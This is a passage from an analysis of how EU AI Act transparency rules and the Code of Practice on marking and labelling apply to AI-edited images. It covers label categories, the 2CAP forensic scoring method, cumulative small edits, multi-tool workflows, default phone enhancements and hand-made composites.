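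The test of whether a picture would mislead viewers comes closest to the purpose of disclosure. It is part of the AI Act's definition of a deep fake and of Article 35 of the Digital Services Act, and YouTube and Patreon have their own versions. It fails when a picture is separated from its context. For example, a magazine might use AI to add floodwater to a photograph of a railway station and print it with an article on climate scenarios, where readers understand that the picture is an illustration. If someone then copies the picture without the article and it circulates as news, the magazine may still have had nothing to label, since only the audience it could foresee counts.

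The rules that software can apply do not account for how an edit affects the viewer. Rules about meaning and deception address this, but they are better suited to publishers, who know their audience, than to the providers who have to place the mark.

### Labels for degrees of AI involvement

Some proposals replace the single line with labels for different degrees of AI involvement. In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, asked publishers to sort content into two categories:

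- "Fully AI-generated" content was content that a system had produced autonomously, with no authentic material by a human author.
- "AI-assisted" content had mixed human and AI involvement, and the AI affected its meaning, factual accuracy, emotional tone or another element that could make it falsely appear authentic.

The examples of AI-assisted content included object removal, face replacement, beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, and colour adjustments that change skin tone. They also included small edits with large effects, such as removing noise so that an interviewee seems to be somewhere else. Under the plan, a common EU icon would show the category, and a viewer who interacted with it would learn exactly what AI had made or changed.

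These categories would not have settled which pictures need a label, because they applied only to content that already qualified as a deep fake or as a text on a matter of public interest. Bontcheva and colleagues expressly left the scope of the definitions and exceptions to the Commission's guidelines. The categories' wording was also awkward, because an assistive function is a reason for an exemption in the AI Act, but "AI-assisted" content needed a label under the draft Code.

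The taxonomy "has been completely removed" from the second draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), dated 5 March. The announcement gives no separate reason, but describes the new draft as simpler, more flexible and less of a burden for signatories. Law firms welcomed the change. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), the categories would have placed a significant and continuing burden of classification on deployers. A newspaper would have had to decide for each deep fake whether any authentic human material remained in it, and readers would have gained little if both kinds needed a label anyway.

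AI Central's newsletter article *What Counts as AI-Generated?* criticized the removal for leaving open the point at which content becomes AI-generated and must be disclosed. The second draft does leave that point undefined, but the first draft had not defined it either.

The final Code of June 2026 brought back the distinction as a choice of voluntary icons. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the icon for fully generated content covers a deep fake or text with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting, while the icon for modified content covers existing human-made material that AI has partially changed. Examples of modified content include a photograph in which a politician's face replaces another, or a real photograph of an empty apartment that AI has furnished. Freshfields reports that user tests in several member states found icons much easier to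 notice and understand when they included a word such as "modified".

The definitions of fully generated and modified content leave a gap between them. If a designer generates a photograph and then retouches it by hand, the result is not fully generated, because a human had editorial control, and it is not modified content, because it did not start as human-made. The publisher can use the basic icon with an explanation, which is accurate but does not show viewers the category at a glance. The icon for modified content also covers both a swapped face in a news picture and a virtual sofa, though the swapped face matters far more. Sekwenz also points out that the icons do not settle the threshold below which an AI edit needs no visible disclosure.

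Graded labels also depend on honest grading. Since milder wording makes content more credible, publishers have a reason to choose the mildest grade they can defend.

### Separate scores for camera and scene

*Beyond Real or Fake*, a November 2026 image-forensics paper by researchers at Google, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, replaces a single scale with two scores. In its method, 2CAP, one network analyzes traces of capture and processing, and another analyzes the picture's content. Either the traces or the content can change without much change in the other.

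When a trusted original is available, 2CAP scores how similar a picture is to it in scene and in camera traces. Photographs with only mild changes, such as compression, score high on both. Photographs that a generative model has restyled, for instance with a different background blur or colour temperature, keep a high scene score but get a low camera score. Scores vary more for pictures with a replaced or inserted object, because the edit may be small or large. This method would suit a cleaned-up night shot, which shows the same street with altered camera traces.

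2CAP classifies a picture as camera-captured, retouched, locally tampered or fully synthetic, without needing the original for comparison. In a test on 3,200 pictures, 800 of each class, it reached an F1 score of 0.906. F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. The best of ten rival methods reached 0.767. The camera network alone reached 0.775 and the scene network alone 0.781, which supports the claim that the two carry different information. 2CAP's AUC was 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means perfect separation of the classes.

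The results are less impressive for ordinary phone photographs:

- The class that 2CAP recognised worst was the untouched camera picture, with an F1 score of 0.836.
- On pictures derived from Flickr8K, a collection that the researchers had kept out of training, its AUC was 0.859, while the best rival reached 0.996.
- On VISION, a held-out collection of pictures from phones and tablets, its predicted probabilities were further from the truth than those of all ten rivals.

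The comparison between 2CAP and competing methods is not fully matched, because those methods were trained on somewhat different data and the researchers had looked at the main test set during development. All the retouched pictures came from one generative system, so 2CAP may partly have learned to recognise that system. Two sources of camera pictures, VISION and the Dresden collection, date from 2017 and 2010, before neural networks did much of the processing in phones. Current phones may weaken the capture traces before saving the file, which could cause 2CAP to misclassify an unedited night shot as retouched.

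The paper acknowledges that benign processing can weaken these traces. It treats the four classes as reference cases because real pictures often go through several operations, such as a local edit followed by denoising and recompression. The map that locates changes can also miss removals, because it highlights areas of the new picture that have no close match in the original. If someone removes the man from the doorway and the wall behind him looks like the rest of the wall, every area has a match and the map highlights nothing.

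The researchers also tested a way to reach a decision from such evidence. They gave AI models 400 pairs of pictures, together with the two scores and the map, and had the models describe what had changed. A fixed rule then rejected pictures with changes to people's biometric features, or with people or sensitive objects added, removed or replaced. Human reviewers had accepted 365 of the pairs and rejected 35. The best model's results agreed with the reviewers in 98.2% of cases and caught 33 of the 35 rejected pairs. Accepting every pair would have agreed in 91.25%. Even with the two scores, someone still had to write the rule about which changes matter, but the rule could vary by use and be stricter for a newspaper than for a family album.

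### Small edits that add up

Suppose a law required a mark only when an AI edit changed more than 5% of a picture. Someone could make twenty edits of 4% each, in different places, and change 80% of the picture without needing a mark. If the edits were placed at random and partly overlapped, they would still change about 56% of it (1 − 0.96²⁰).

The same thing can happen under any rule that compares each edit only with the previous version of the picture. If someone edits a photograph of a 200-person rally by removing one person at a time, each removal hardly changes what the photograph shows, but after 190 removals only ten people remain.

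The EU text does not clearly prevent a series of small edits from escaping the marking requirement. Article 50(2) compares the output with the input data, and the European Commission asks whether the AI system altered that input significantly "during its output generation process". On a natural reading, the input to the tenth edit is the result of the ninth. An authority could answer that paragraph 92 exempts only content altered in a minor way, and that the finished picture has been altered more than that. No example in the guidelines deals with a series of edits.

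Comparing the final picture with the first capture measures the total change, which at 80% is far above the limit, however many steps led to it. The comparison also gives the right answer when edits cancel out, as when someone adds a tree and later removes it. But it has the faults of whatever measure it uses, so a pixel count would still flag denoising and miss a changed digit. It also doesn't show who or what made the changes. If an artist repainted 60% of a photograph by hand and AI then changed another 4%, the comparison would show 64%. The first saved picture may also already contain detail invented by the camera.

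Whether anyone can make the comparison depends on who holds the first capture:

- An editing program can do it as long as all the edits take place inside it. It has the original and the mask of every AI edit, so it can keep a running total of the area that AI has changed. In the example, the total reaches 8% with the second edit, and the program would mark the picture from then on.
- A second program that receives the saved result can continue the count only if the file contains the earlier masks or an earlier version.
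- A newspaper can ask its photographer for the camera file, as World Press Photo does with its finalists.
- A platform normally receives only the final file, and an authority would have to ask whoever still has the original.

The first draft of the Code would have helped with the second program. Bontcheva and colleagues wanted providers to check the provenance information of every input and to record each later step, whether by AI or by a person, separately from the earlier ones. The final Code made this history optional, so edits across unrelated programs can be added up only if the records have been kept.

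The labelling duty, by contrast, requires a deployer to judge the finished picture as a whole, so a newspaper that publishes the emptied square has published a deep fake even if the picture took 190 small edits.

### Edits split between tools

Using several programs for one picture creates the same problem as a long series of edits, and is harder to address because a different company is responsible for each step. A provider has to mark the output of its own system but is not responsible for what other systems did before or after. If one step does require a mark, providers who have signed the Code must try to preserve the mark's metadata, so it should survive later AI edits. But the picture can still go unmarked if each company's share of the editing is too small to require a mark.

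A company could gain little by splitting one feature among several of its own models. For production workflows such as film and advertising, the European Commission requires a mark only on the final output. An authority would probably also judge an automatic sequence inside one editing program by its finished result.

Professional publishers cannot avoid the labelling duty by splitting up the work, because the Commission's description of a deployer's authority expressly includes decentralised workflows. An agency that passes a picture through three programs and two freelancers under its own control is still responsible for labelling the result.

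### The same change without AI

As the rally photograph showed, the AI Act leaves this gap open, and the Digital Services Act covers only part of it. *Drowning in AI Slop* applied a rule that covers all tools. It classified posts as generated or manipulated whether the maker had used a generative model, computer graphics or ordinary photo editing software. It also included all digital graphic design, such as infographics, because the researchers could no longer tell how people had made it. This works for a study of posts, but a duty to mark files on the same basis would apply to nearly every poster and chart, and the marks would no longer help anyone find AI content.

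Article 50(2) does seem to cover one variant. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with other software, could open an ordinary photo editor and remove the man from the doorway with the clone tool. No generative model would produce any of the pixels, but under paragraph 63 of the guidelines, the article may apply to an agent whose action results in an AI-manipulated image that people can see. The agent's provider might therefore have to mark a picture that would need no mark if a person had made the same edit with the same tool.

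### Enhancement that nobody chose

A phone maker's duty to mark images does not depend on whether the owner asked for an enhancement or it was on by default. The European Commission holds providers responsible for marking regardless of who uses the system, and Article 50(2) does not require anyone to have requested the change. If AI zoom needs a mark when the owner turns it on, it also needs one when it runs automatically.

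The two duties leave a gap. A newspaper that prints a night shot with a false plate number has to label it, even if nobody there knew of the error. But the only company that knows which network ran will normally leave night shots unmarked, because it cannot tell which of them contain a changed digit. A photographer could look up the phone's settings, but an editor who receives the file by email has little information about how the image was processed.

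Defaults could also work in favour of disclosure. The first draft of the Code proposed that providers build in a visible label that is on unless the user turns it off. The guidelines allow visible marks in addition to the hidden ones but do not require them.

### AI-made parts that a person puts in place

Someone can generate a picture of a woman with one program, cut her out and paste her into a photograph of a house with a conventional editor. The generator's provider has to mark the picture of the woman. Mixed material can count as synthetic content, but the editor contains no AI, so the editor's maker has no duty to mark the composite or carry over the metadata. The composite may therefore have no readable mark, unless a watermark survives in a pasted area large enough for a detector to read.

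A publisher might argue that no label is necessary either, because the AI system made only a harmless picture of a woman and a human made the false scene. Article 50(4) gives this some support, since it refers to an AI system that generates or manipulates content "constituting a deep fake". A court would probably reject the argument, because the composite is still partly AI-generated, it misleads viewers about who was at the house, and the publisher's staff used the AI system for that purpose. Accepting the argument would also make the duty depend on whether the last step was a click in an AI tool or a paste command. But the guidelines contain no example of an AI-generated part that someone placed by hand, so for now the answer rests on the purpose of the Act.
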